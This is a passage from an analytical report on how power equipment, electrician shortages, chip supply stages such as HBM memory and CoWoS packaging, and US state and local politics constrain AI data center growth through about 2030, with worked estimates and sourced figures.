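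On this evidence, large transformers should become somewhat easier to get from 2028 but probably won't be plentiful before 2030 unless demand slows. Wood Mackenzie analyst Ben Boucher is more pessimistic and told Quartz that the constraints will last well into the 2030s. New buyers of heavy-duty turbines will probably have to wait until the early 2030s.

### Skilled workers

Building more factories can't relieve the shortage of workers to install transformers and turbines. American electricity demand was flat for about 15 years, and Seiple and colleagues argue that the industry lost much of its skilled workforce in that time. They mention that nuclear plants have asked 80-year-old technicians to return to work. The contractors able to build gas plants were already filling their schedules through 2031.

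Strazik said GE Vernova doesn't turn a turbine reservation into an order until the customer has a firm schedule, including a gas pipeline and a construction contractor. A customer without a contractor may therefore hold a production slot that another customer could use sooner.

Electricians are probably the hardest group to replace, because both data centers and power plants need them in large numbers. They install the switchgear, cables, backup supplies and controls, and their work continues after the building's exterior is finished. An American apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, most of it spent working under qualified electricians. If the industry doubled its intake in early 2027, the first additional apprentices would qualify around 2031. They would do useful work before then but also take up some of their supervisors' time.

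High pay draws electricians to large projects, but this takes them away from other sites unless they come from trades or regions with too little work. Manufacturers can also assemble more of the equipment before shipping it, which moves some of the work into factories, where training for a single task is quicker. GE Vernova hired workers about a year before its latest increase in turbine output so that they could learn beside experienced staff. A building site is less able to train people this way, because its crew breaks up when the project ends.

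The labor shortage may get worse as the equipment shortage eases. If transformers and turbines arrive in much larger numbers from 2028, the projects that were waiting for them will all need electricians at the same time. Labor would then become the main limit on many sites, even if the number of electricians does not fall.

### Signs that a shortage is easing

Prices should respond early, because manufacturers can change their quotes long before they finish a factory. Prices had not clearly fallen by late 2026. In October, *Global Transformer Shortage in 2026* (Fazal, 2026) still explained why transformer prices were rising. Strazik said in December that comparable turbine contracts cost 10% to 20% more than at the end of 2025. He had given the same range in July for the second half of the year, so turbine prices may have stopped accelerating. Average prices per kilowatt can mislead, because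 they rise in a quarter with many small turbines even if no individual price has changed.

Falling orders are a weaker sign. GE Vernova's orders for grid equipment fell by 9% in the third quarter of 2026, according to finanzen.at's *GE Vernova's Orders Jumped 96%* (2026), an investment column that plays down the fall. The company expected its largest grid orders of the year in the following quarter. Turbine orders may also have peaked. GE Vernova signed contracts for 21 GW in the first quarter of 2026 (GE Vernova, 2026) and 20 GW in the second. The change in its total implies about 11 GW in the third, and it expected 15 to 20 GW in the fourth, which makes roughly 70 GW for the year. For the queue to reach 150 GW by the end of 2027, the company would need only 33 to 38 GW of new contracts in 2027, because it would ship just 20 GW. Orders could therefore fall by half while the queue still grew.

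Cancelled reservations would shorten the queue for gas turbines faster. GE Vernova expects at least 90 of the 150 GW, or 60%, to be firm orders, compared with 46% in June 2026. If the firm share stays near 46%, customers are probably having trouble with contractors, pipelines or financing. A cancellation by SoftBank alone could matter, because its contract for slightly less than 8 GW at a single site in Ohio equals about three months of GE Vernova's output at the 2030 rate. GE Vernova has already collected more than half of the contract's value, which makes a cancellation less likely.

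New suppliers can also end a shortage, and established manufacturers may not anticipate them. Strazik said he could estimate the supply of heavy-duty turbines for the next six years but was less sure how much smaller machines would add. GE Vernova has built a 5 MW solid-state transformer, which uses electronic switches to help convert the voltage, and planned to deliver it to a large cloud company by the end of 2026. GE Vernova didn't expect orders before 2027, and a 5 MW device inside a data center can't replace a substation transformer that carries hundreds of megawatts.

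The most direct sign that the shortages are easing would be shorter waits for new orders. For large transformers, a new survey would have to show an average wait well below 128 weeks. The wait for GE Vernova's turbines was 4.9 years in September 2026, and it would be no longer at the end of 2027 if the company then had about 134 GW or less under contract. To stay within that total, GE Vernova could sign only about 20 GW of new contracts in 2027, less than a third of what it signed in 2026.

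## Find the tightest step in chip supply

A data center with power and transformers still needs chips, and nearly every advanced AI chip passes through the same few factories. The tightest step, or binding constraint, is the one that allows the fewest finished chips a year. It was packaging in 2024 and probably memory in 2025.

### How companies make an AI chip

Nvidia's B300, its best-selling AI chip in late 2025, has two large processor dies and eight stacks of memory. The dies are made on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. Lithography machines project the circuit patterns onto the wafer, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's leading-edge wafers, meaning those of the 3 nm and 5 nm manufacturing generations. Samsung and Intel are its only rivals.

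Three companies, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory dies. TSMC then joins processors and memory in a packaging process it calls CoWoS. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that the parts sit side by side on a thin sheet of silicon, whose wiring is much denser than ordinary packaging allows. Testing machines, mostly from Advantest and Teradyne, check the parts before and after packaging. Finally, contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta build the chips into servers.

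Some steps take much longer to expand than others. TSMC announced its first Arizona chip factory, or fab, in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). 권 and 박 (2026) report in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청* that SK hynix committed to its M15X memory plant in April 2024 and expects full capacity at the end of 2026. Packaging can be quicker to expand. TSMC bought a display factory from Innolux in August 2024 and planned to start small-scale packaging there by the end of 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024).

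| Step | Suppliers | Time to add capacity | Latest capacity figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | Some customers are already asking about 2030 | 17 sold in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Leading-edge wafers | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | About 4 years for the first Arizona fab | 1.1 million in the fourth quarter of 2025 |
| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | Almost 3 years for M15X | $11.2 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025 |
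| Packaging | TSMC and subcontractors | Little more than a year in an existing building | 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month at TSMC in 2026 |

Testing and server assembly are harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the source of the table's wafer and memory figures, leaves out servers and networking. These steps need less specialized factories, so they are probably easier to expand, although servers can still run short of particular parts. An analyst on TSMC's October 2026 earnings call mentioned a tight supply of lasers for network links.

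Extra capacity also takes time to reach customers. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes a processor wafer about ten weeks before the chip is sold and begins packaging it about eight weeks before the sale.

### Count the finished chips

To compare the steps, we can convert each one's capacity into finished chips:

chips from wafers = wafers × good dies per wafer / dies per chip × packaging yield

chips from packaging = packaging wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

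chips from memory = value of HBM supply / (GB per chip × price per GB) × packaging yield

Packaging yield is the share of packages that work. It appears in all three lines because a failed package also wastes the dies and memory inside it.

The table compares the H100 in 2024 with the B300 in 2025. Epoch AI estimated the wafer counts and collected the packaging and memory totals. Asterisks mark figures based on rougher assumptions.

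| Input | H100, 2024 | B300, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nm wafers, worldwide | 1.7 million | 2.4 million |
| Good dies per wafer | 42* | 42* |
| Dies per chip | 1 | 2 |
| CoWoS wafers | 312,000 | 645,000 |
| Packages per CoWoS wafer | 29* | 16* |
| HBM supply | $18 billion | $35 billion |
| Memory per chip | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM price per GB | $15* | $15* |
| Packaging yield | 97%* | 94%* |

About 60 dies of this size fit on a wafer. If 70% of them work, which is within Epoch AI's range of 50% to 85%, each wafer yields 42 good dies. A B300 package covers about 2,700 square millimeters. Only about 16 packages fit on a wafer, rather than the 26 you get by dividing the areas, because square packages leave unused space at the edge of a round wafer.

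The memory price comes from Epoch AI's estimate that the components of an H200, which is an H100 with more memory, cost $3,480. The processor die costs roughly $420, packaging $410 and other parts $500. That leaves about $2,150 for 141 GB of memory, or $15 per GB.

For the B300, the calculation is:

Wafers: 2.4 million × 42 / 2 × 0.94 ≈ 47 million
Packaging: 645,000 × 16 × 0.94 ≈ 9.7 million
Memory: $35 billion / (288 × $15) × 0.94 ≈ 7.6 million

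| Step | Most H100s possible in 2024 | Most B300s possible in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 69 million | 47 million |
| Packaging | 8.8 million | 9.7 million |
| Memory | 15 million | 7.6 million |

These figures are maximums because they assume that the whole world's supply goes into one type of chip. Packaging sets the limit in 2024 and memory in 2025, partly because newer chips need more memory. The supply of HBM nearly doubled in value, but a B300 has 3.6 times as much memory as an H100, so the available memory was enough for only half as many chips.

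If a B300 is about as fast as a B200, which does the work of 2.27 H100s, then 7.6 million B300s equal about 17 million H100s. The limit on total computing power therefore almost doubled in a year, even though the limit on the number of chips fell.

The ranking is less certain for 2025 than for 2024. Packaging would again be the tightest step if memory cost less than about $11.80 per GB. But Epoch AI's quarterly estimates suggest that memory was the tightest step. In the last quarter of 2025, the four largest US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used 97% of the world's HBM and 84% of CoWoS packaging capacity.

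A high share does not by itself prove a shortage. Manufacturers make HBM almost entirely for AI chips, so we would expect AI companies to buy nearly all of it even if supply were plentiful. The four designers' share also rose because US export controls stopped most sales to China. Sold-out order books and rising prices are better evidence that memory was scarce.

Leading-edge wafers were a looser limit. Epoch AI's estimates of the four designers' share in 2025 range from 10% to 12%, with the highest in *AI chip supply chain constraints*. Most of the rest went into phones, computers and networking equipment. An AI company that wanted more wafers could outbid a phone maker, but HBM had no comparable group of buyers outside AI.

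### How the packaging shortage eased

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so the figures below come from industry analysts. The growth rates use the middle of each range.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | — |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 159% |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 87% |
| 2026, Epoch AI's figure | 90,000–110,000 | 43% |
| 2026, higher estimate from June | 120,000–140,000 | 86% |

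CoWoS capacity rose almost fivefold in the two years to the end of 2025, and forecasts were repeatedly too low. In 2024, TSMC planned to expand capacity by more than 60% a year until 2026, according to AnandTech's *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Every Year Through 2026*. At 60% a year, capacity would have reached about 59,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, but TSMC passed that level a year early. In December 2024, TrendForce relayed a forecast of 90,000. The June 2026 estimate, which TrendForce (2026) took from a newspaper citing institutional investors, is about 45% higher than that.

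The shortage was worst around the beginning of 2025, when the four designers used 98% to 99% of CoWoS capacity. According to Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in early 2025 that advanced packaging capacity had quadrupled in under two years but was still a bottleneck. By the second quarter the designers' share had dropped to 83%, so the shortage eased just over two years after AI demand took off in 2023.

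The CoWoS shortage didn't disappear, though. TrendForce's June 2026 report describes a gap of about 20% between supply and demand, narrowing to 10% by the end of the year. That is hard to reconcile with 16% of capacity left over in late 2025. Demand may have jumped in 2026, and the spare capacity may have been of the wrong type. Epoch AI notes that stocks of the older version of CoWoS built up in mid-2025 while the version the B300 needs stayed in short supply.

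The memory shortage could also have made packaging capacity look more plentiful than it was. A packaging line with no memory to attach sits idle, and that idle time counts as spare capacity. If memory supply improves quickly, packaging may become the limit again.

### Memory through 2030

In October 2026, SK hynix (2026) forecast that demand for memory would exceed supply through 2030, because the newest processes are difficult and new factories are slow to build. On its earnings call the next day, the company said its ordinary memory (DRAM) and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were effectively sold out through 2029. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as the company could supply.

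SK hynix benefits from this forecast, since customers who expect a long shortage sign long contracts. Its shares rose almost 11% on the day of the call. The capacity it describes as "sold out" also includes volumes still under negotiation. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026), signed long-term agreements with 14 customers cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. Some of the requests may also be duplicates, as with transformer orders.

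However, the signed agreements include deposits, which makes them better evidence than requests alone. SK hynix also kept 80% of its revenue as operating profit in the third quarter, and it could hardly charge prices that high if buyers had an alternative. In May, Epoch AI reported that the memory bottleneck was expected to last through 2027.

The growth of packaging shows how much memory AI companies could use. If CoWoS capacity rises steadily from 70,000 wafers a month to 130,000 during 2026, TSMC can package about 1.2 million wafers in the year. (Multiplying the year-end rate by 12 would give almost 1.6 million, a mistake that Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain* warns against.) Filling all of them with B300s would take

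1.2 million × 16 × 288 GB ≈ 5.5 billion GB

At $15 per GB, the 2025 supply was about 2.3 billion GB. Memory production would have to grow about 2.4-fold in one year to keep up.

HBM revenue is a poor guide to whether that is happening, because prices have changed so much. SK hynix's total revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 4.3 times that of a year earlier, and much of the increase came from higher prices.

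Chip designers can also respond by using less memory per chip. Some of SK hynix's customers, reportedly including Nvidia, are moving from stacks of 12 memory dies to stacks of eight. The same number of dies then makes 50% more stacks. In the 2025 calculation, this change would raise the number of chips that memory supply could support from 7.6 million to 11.4 million. Packaging, which could support 9.7 million, would then become the tightest step.

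Each of the extra chips would have only 192 GB of memory, so companies would have to spread a large AI model over more of them. SK hynix expects larger dies in its next generation of HBM to make up much of the lost memory. Even so, the 50% gain requires no new factory, and a forecast that assumes fixed chip designs would leave it out.

### Wafers and the machines that make them

TSMC described its supply in gloomier terms as 2026 went on. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reports that in June its chief executive, C.C. Wei, called supply "a little bit tight" and said the company was trying not to become the bottleneck. At a ceremony in Arizona on December 4, he jokingly told customers that he had no more wafers to share, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, followed him on stage and asked for more.

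The move to newer chips explains much of the change. The four designers used about 380,000 leading-edge wafers in 2025, many of them 5 nm. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses 3 nm. If AI's need for wafers grew 1.6-fold a year, the same rate as its power use, and all of them were 3 nm by 2027, AI companies would need about 980,000 that year. That is 55% of the world's annual rate of 3 nm production at the end of 2025. AI companies would no longer be a small customer that could easily outbid the others.

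TSMC is spending heavily to expand. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) gives its capital expenditure for the year as $60 to $64 billion. Analysts expect $75 billion on average in 2027. The company has nearly 20 factories under construction, and it expects to more than double its annual capacity for 2 nm chips, the newest generation, in 2027. It also broke its usual practice of not adding capacity to a generation that has reached its target. The call transcript published by 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, gives these dates for new 3 nm fabs:

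| Location | Planned volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

TSMC announced the additional Tainan fab in October 2026, less than two years before it is due to open. Preparations may have begun earlier, but this is much faster than TSMC's first leading-edge fab in the United States, in Arizona. The usual estimate of three to five years for a new fab may therefore be too long for an experienced company expanding at home.

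Before committing the money, TSMC sent its own teams to American data centers to check on construction and power. Wei said the findings were good. A chipmaker has a strong reason to check carefully, because its factories would sit idle if customers could not plug in their chips.

Wei blames the wafer shortage on the companies that make chipmaking machines. At the Arizona ceremony, he named ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research and told his customers to complain to them instead, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電董座魏哲家：沒有多餘晶圓了*. ASML expects demand for its lithography machines to exceed its production capacity in 2027 and 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

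We can also roughly convert ASML's sales into chips. We assume that an EUV machine exposes an average of 100 wafers an hour throughout the year and that a 3 nm wafer needs 20 exposures.

100 × 8,760 / 20 ≈ 44,000 wafers a year per machine

At the third-quarter rate, ASML sells 68 EUV machines a year. If half go to processor factories and the rest to memory makers, the 34 machines in processor factories add capacity for 1.5 million wafers a year. That is about as many 3 nm wafers as the world made in 2025, and enough for about 29 million chips the size of the B300.

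The machines ASML makes in a year could therefore support far more AI chips than the 2025 memory supply could. But not all of that capacity will go to AI, because the same machines are also needed for phone and computer chips and for the newer 2 nm factories. ASML's output limits how fast all leading-edge chipmaking can grow, and AI's growth within that limit depends on how much capacity other customers give up.

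### Supply shocks

The calculations so far assume that factories keep running, but a war or an accident could interrupt production. Chipmakers use helium to cool wafers inside their machines, and Qatar normally produces roughly a third of the world's supply. The 2026 Gulf conflict put that supply at risk. Chip factories can recycle some helium and can outbid most other users, since the gas is a small part of a chip's cost. Any disruption was too small to stop TSMC's wafer shipments from rising in the third quarter of 2026.

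A temporary loss also affects forecasts differently from a slow expansion. If a shock stops production for three months and growth then resumes at its previous rate, output stays about three months behind its old path. Growth would stay slower for years only if the shock destroyed factories or scared off investment. The concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan is the greatest risk of this kind. TSMC does all of its advanced packaging in Asia, so even its Arizona wafers must go to Taiwan to become finished AI chips.

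### Whether the next shortages will ease as quickly

The history of chip packaging suggests that a current shortage may not be permanent. Analysts called CoWoS packaging the decisive constraint in 2024, and TSMC then expanded it faster than almost anyone had forecast. The financial incentive to expand supply is at least as strong today. SK hynix plans to spend significantly more on new capacity in 2027, and Epoch AI mentions reports that customers have offered to pay for the company's production lines and EUV machines.

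Manufacturers can also get more from their existing factories. TSMC is converting 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm chips, and memory makers can switch ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. Wei says high component prices are already hurting sales of consumer electronics. Lower sales should leave more wafers for AI.

But packaging was unusually easy to expand. It started at about 14,500 wafers a month, compared with roughly 320,000 a month for leading-edge processors in 2025. Its machines are less advanced, and TSMC could install them in a former display factory. A new processor or memory fab needs much more equipment, including EUV machines from a single supplier that already expects to fall short of demand for two years. Processor and memory makers are bidding for the same machines, so easing one shortage can delay relief for the other.

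The shortages can also worsen each other. 聯合新聞網 reports that the makers of chipmaking machines are short of memory, capacitors and power-management chips because AI companies have reserved so much of the supply. The memory shortage is therefore slowing production of the machines that would make more memory.

Memory makers are wary of overbuilding as well. SK hynix is putting up its new factory buildings earlier than planned, but it plans to open the clean rooms in phases and install machines only as demand appears. Having the buildings ready shortens the wait for new supply if demand holds up, but the announced factories could add little supply for years if the company worries about a glut.

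Processor wafers will probably become easier to get in 2028, when all four new 3 nm fabs should be running and AI companies will still have other customers to outbid. Memory will probably stay tight for longer, because AI already uses nearly all the HBM and most new supply has to come from new factories or converting lines that make other memory, which is also scarce. SK hynix's date of 2030 is plausible, but packaging capacity exceeded forecasts by so much that 2028 or 2029 would not be surprising.

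Growth can still be rapid during a shortage that lasts until then. The HBM market almost doubled in value in 2025, a year when memory was probably the tightest step, and worldwide production of leading-edge wafers rose by about 53%. By comparison, Britain's railway network grew by 35% in its fastest year of the 1840s boom.

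## Judge whether governments speed up building or block it

Many people expect governments to overcome the shortages of power, equipment and chips because leaders see AI as a contest between nations. President Trump, one of the industry's strongest supporters, warned at a rally in Ohio that data centers would "go to China" if the state turned them away, according to CBS News' *Data center boom puts Republicans in a bind before midterm elections* (2026).

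This argument works only if the government that wants to win also controls whatever is in short supply. In the United States, states, counties and cities grant most permissions to build, and many became less willing to do so in 2026.

### The permissions an American site needs

The times below are rough, and a lawsuit can lengthen any of them.

| Permission | Who usually grants it | Typical time |
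|---|---|---|
| Zoning and site plan | City or county | A few months to a year |
| Air permit for turbines and backup generators | State environmental agency, under federal law | A few months for small sources, a year or more for large ones |
| Stormwater permit for construction | State environmental agency | Days to weeks |
| Water supply and wastewater | Local utility or state agency | Several months |
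| Filling wetlands or streams | US Army Corps of Engineers | About two months under a general permit, often over a year for an individual one |
| Route for a transmission line | State utility commission, plus federal agencies on federal land | 6 to 12 months in Wisconsin once the application is complete, up to ten years for some long lines |

The ten-year figure comes from IFP, a think tank that studied American sites for AI around 2024. IFP concluded that developers who needed power soon should generate it on site, because new power lines and grid connections for new power plants both faced long delays.

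Developers can apply for most of these permissions at the same time, so the total wait depends on the slowest one. Suppose zoning takes 8 months, the air permit 12, and approval of a line 30:

max(8, 12, 30) = 30 months

Halving the time for the air permit would not open the site any sooner in this case. Federal agencies can therefore speed up their own reviews a great deal without changing when a site opens. A data center on private land with no wetlands may need hardly any federal permission.

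### What Washington has done since 2025

In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order on permits for data centers. It applies to projects that cost at least $500 million or add more than 100 MW of load, and it directs federal agencies to shorten their environmental reviews. That September, the Environmental Protection Agency said developers could start building the non-emitting parts of a site before they had an air permit.

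No site seems to have received power by late 2026 because of these changes. This is weak evidence that they failed, because they had little time to work. The largest data centers take a little under two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so a project that started because of the July order would usually open in 2027. The same delay means that the order can't explain much of the growth in capacity up to 2026.

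The Energy Department has also offered federal land for data centers. In 2025 it chose four sites from its nuclear and research complex, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, and aimed to have data centers operating there by the end of 2027. Even on schedule, they would have added no capacity by late 2026. Developers on federal land don't have to buy a site and may avoid some local zoning, but they still need turbines, transformers and chips.

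Emergency orders have had a more immediate effect. Under the Federal Power Act, the energy secretary can require a power plant to keep running for 90 days at a time. In May 2025, he issued such orders for the 1,420 MW Campbell coal plant in Michigan and two units totaling 760 MW at Eddystone in Pennsylvania, days before their owners planned to close them. He has renewed the orders repeatedly and issued similar ones for other plants.

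These orders did not connect any new data centers, though keeping an old plant can be as useful as building a new one in a region that is short of generation. Eddystone's 760 MW equals about 12% of the 6.6 GW by which PJM missed its target in the December 2025 auction. It does nothing for a site like Port Washington, which lacks a line. The orders are also expensive. Campbell's owner reported a net cost of $80 million for the first 131 days:

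$80 million / (1,420 MW × 131 days) ≈ $430 per megawatt per day

That is almost 30% more than the record price in PJM's auction, and it buys an old plant that may need repairs.

Stronger measures need action by Congress or cooperation from the states. Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026) describes a Senate permitting bill that needed 60 votes to open debate on November 9, when Republicans held 53 seats. The bill would also make data centers pay for the grid upgrades they require. Capstone's *Data Centers' Collision Course with the Ballot Box* predicted that utilities would resist the Energy Department's attempt to have FERC override the states on grid connections.

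### The Texas pause

Texas paused data center approvals twice in 2026. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of projects seeking a grid connection. ERCOT responded by pausing Batch Zero and its approvals to energize data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. On September 21, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers until the audit was complete.

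During the second pause, the automated filing system at the environmental agency, which grants air and stormwater permits, kept approving some construction permits, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The agency suspended those permits after campaigners noticed, then shut down the system and asked for paper applications.

Abbott lost re-election on November 3. Ten days later, his office told the agency that ERCOT had finished collecting information on how data centers affect communities. The agency was issuing permits again by November 16. One of the first went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data center at Starbase, as FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports.

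The grid pause appears to have continued. National Law Review found no sign by November 28 that ERCOT had lifted it. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported that ERCOT was still working on the audit on December 3, and planned to finish it by December 10 and discuss it with the utility commission on December 17.

Texas's next governor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office on January 19 and has promised a moratorium until the legislature passes new protections. The legislative session ends on May 31, but the moratorium could last longer if Hinojosa's party and the Republicans, who still control the state senate, can't agree. *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* cites an investor who points to an interview in which Hinojosa said the moratorium would apply only to new permits. According to the research firm Modo Energy, about 25 GW is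 already under construction in Texas and another 4.6 GW has permits. A further 90 GW is at an earlier stage.

### How much the Texas pause could delay

Four estimates of the capacity at stake in Texas differ widely. Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* adds up planned projects. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports an estimate that the research firm BNEF made just after the audit began. *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval* (Doan, Ford and Eckhouse) quotes an analyst at GLJ Research. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) gives the lowest figure.

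| Estimate | Capacity | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanview | 88.4 GW | Planned capacity in Texas |
| BNEF | 49.8 GW | Load that the audit could delay |
| GLJ Research | About 13 GW | Capacity immediately exposed to the new governor's policy |
| Rystad Energy | 1.5 to 3 GW | Capacity that a new permit pause would delay |

Most of the difference comes from what each firm counts. Much of the planned capacity would never open even without a pause, and a pause does not delay a project that wouldn't have needed its permit for another year. Rystad Energy also expects some developers to apply for stormwater permits early so they can clear land before a new pause begins.

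If the pauses last a year longer than its main case, Rystad Energy expects the United States to have about 170 GW of data centers at the end of 2029, instead of 177 GW. It expects developers to add 121 GW over the four years from 2027 to 2030, or about 30 GW a year. A 7 GW shortfall is therefore less than three months of building:

7 / 30 × 12 ≈ 2.8 months

Rystad Energy may be too optimistic about Texas. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks individual sites, expects the United States to add 62.2 GW in 2028. Texas accounts for nearly 30% of that, or up to 19 GW. If the Texas capacity were spread evenly over the year and all of it slipped by six months, 2028 would lose about 9 GW, or 15% of the national addition, though much of that would be added in 2029.

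A pause on energising sites also costs more than a pause on permits, because it can delay buildings that already contain chips. Morning Energy's *Election Aftershocks* (2026), a newsletter from the energy analytics firm Enverus, estimates that a year without power costs $8.4 to $14.7 million per megawatt of computing load once the hardware has arrived. At that rate, a finished site with 500 MW of computing load would lose $1.4 to $2.5 billion by waiting from August to December. Before construction, a developer has spent less than $1 million per megawatt.

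### The votes of November 3

American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers on November 3, 2026, and the side that wanted limits won 40 of them. The count comes from the election reference site Ballotpedia, where Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, gives this breakdown of the 40:

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Voters approved a full ban | 5 |
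| Voters approved a partial ban, such as a ban on large sites | 12 |
| Voters approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Voters approved zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Voters rejected a rezoning, a permitted use or a development agreement | 6 |
| Non-binding votes against data centers | 9 |

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a proposed review of industrial projects.

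A second tracker, by the lobbying firm Duane Morris Government Strategies, also lists 41 measures in ten states, according to Montminy (2026) in *Data Centers on the Ballot*. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) confirms the 40-to-1 result after a complete count. Others counted slightly different sets of measures. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) and Morning Energy both report 44 restrictive results and one in favor of data centers. The industry lost almost everywhere by either count.

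The 40 results still exaggerate the effect on construction. Nine of them are nonbinding, and 21 of the 41 measures were in Ohio. Opponents also put measures on the ballot where they expect to win, so the 98% success rate can't be generalized to all communities. Polls are a better guide to national opinion, and they show strong but less extreme opposition. Morning Energy cites one in which support for a nearby data center fell from 43% to 21% in a year.

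The binding limits can be strict, but they mostly affect future projects. In Trenton, Ohio, 80% of voters approved a ban on data centers above 25 MW, a fortieth the size of a 1 GW campus. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that projects with permits or under construction will probably go ahead. Many states protect "vested rights", which means that a local government can't use a new rule to stop a project that already has its approvals, though some states also require the developer to have spent money on the site.

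### Moratoria and lawsuits

Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* counts more than 300 local bans passed before the November votes, but reports that they had delayed only three developments, totaling 2.3 GW. That is 6% of the 38 GW forecast in the article to open by 2027.

The 2.3 GW figure probably understates the effect because it leaves out projects that developers moved or never proposed. Moving a project becomes harder as more places refuse. State legislators introduced 57 bills on data centers and other large loads in 2024 and 445 in 2026, according to Morning Energy.

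Developers sometimes overcome local refusals by suing. In September 2025, the board of Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a data center of about 1.4 GW. The developer and landowners sued, arguing that the township had unlawfully excluded a legitimate use of land. The township settled within weeks and let the project proceed. A small township has little money for a long case, so the threat of a lawsuit may be enough to make it approve a project.

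Residents also sue, so a developer can have every approval and still face delay. In August 2025, a Virginia judge voided the rezoning of about 2,100 acres for data centers because the county had not given proper public notice. Heatmap, a climate and energy news site, reports that residents and environmental groups have sued over a data center near Walnut Cove, North Carolina.

States can override local refusals of data centers, but politicians who support the projects may lose elections. In Utah, a state body that can overrule county zoning approved early plans for the 9 GW Stratos campus. Its chair, Stuart Adams, the longest-serving senate president in the state's history, lost his Republican primary in June 2026 by 43% to 34%. Two county commissioners who supported the project also lost. In Ohio, the Republican candidate for governor, Vivek Ramaswamy, promised to halt approvals of new projects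 until his own data center law passed. His Democratic opponent, Amy Acton, who won, called on the legislature to pass a moratorium that would last until data centers met certain conditions, such as paying all their utility costs. Some Republican candidates opposed data centers even though Trump supported them.

### The estimate of 191 GW at risk

After the election, the energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned data center capacity faced new risk. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports that most of it is in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which all elected governors who had called for a pause.

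Orennia probably added up the planned capacity in states where the election made stricter rules more likely. Cleanview did this and found 158.6 GW, or 41% of the US pipeline, in nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause. It found another 69.2 GW in states where the winner wants other changes, such as ending tax breaks. Orennia's figure lies between 158.6 GW and the combined total of 227.8 GW.

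The 191 GW can't be a forecast of lost construction, since it is more than the 121 GW that Rystad Energy expects the whole country to add by the end of 2030. (Rystad Energy's article also contains a figure of 191 GW, but that is the capacity that developers plan to open in 2029 and 2030.) Of the planned capacity that Rystad Energy does expect, 16% still needs approval:

121 GW × 0.16 ≈ 19 GW

So about a tenth of Orennia's total, or 19 GW, had a good chance of opening but still depended on a political decision. Most of it would probably be delayed rather than cancelled, because the governors have promised pauses instead of permanent bans.

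Slow construction is a bigger problem in this forecast than politics. Rystad Energy expects it to push nearly a third of the capacity due in 2027 and 2028 past its planned year. The risk of new rules slowing construction in the next two years is also fairly low. Barkin and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due in the top 20 states in 2027 was already under construction. *The election's data center glitch*, by Dabbs, cites Aterio figures showing that 86 GW was under construction nationwide in November, including 22.5 GW that was at least three-quarters complete. Any political slowdown should therefore appear mainly from 2028.

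The most lasting change may be the price of reserving grid capacity. From January 2027, Virginia will require large users to commit for 14 years and post collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or $750 million for a 500 MW site. That maximum is 30 times the $50,000 per megawatt that ERCOT asks of some Batch Zero projects. Such rules should drive out speculators and may help serious projects by shortening the queue. Morning Energy expects the queue to grow instead, because developers will apply in more places when each application is less likely to succeed. A company that needs five sites must pursue ten if half succeed, but 15 if only a third do.

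### Wartime America

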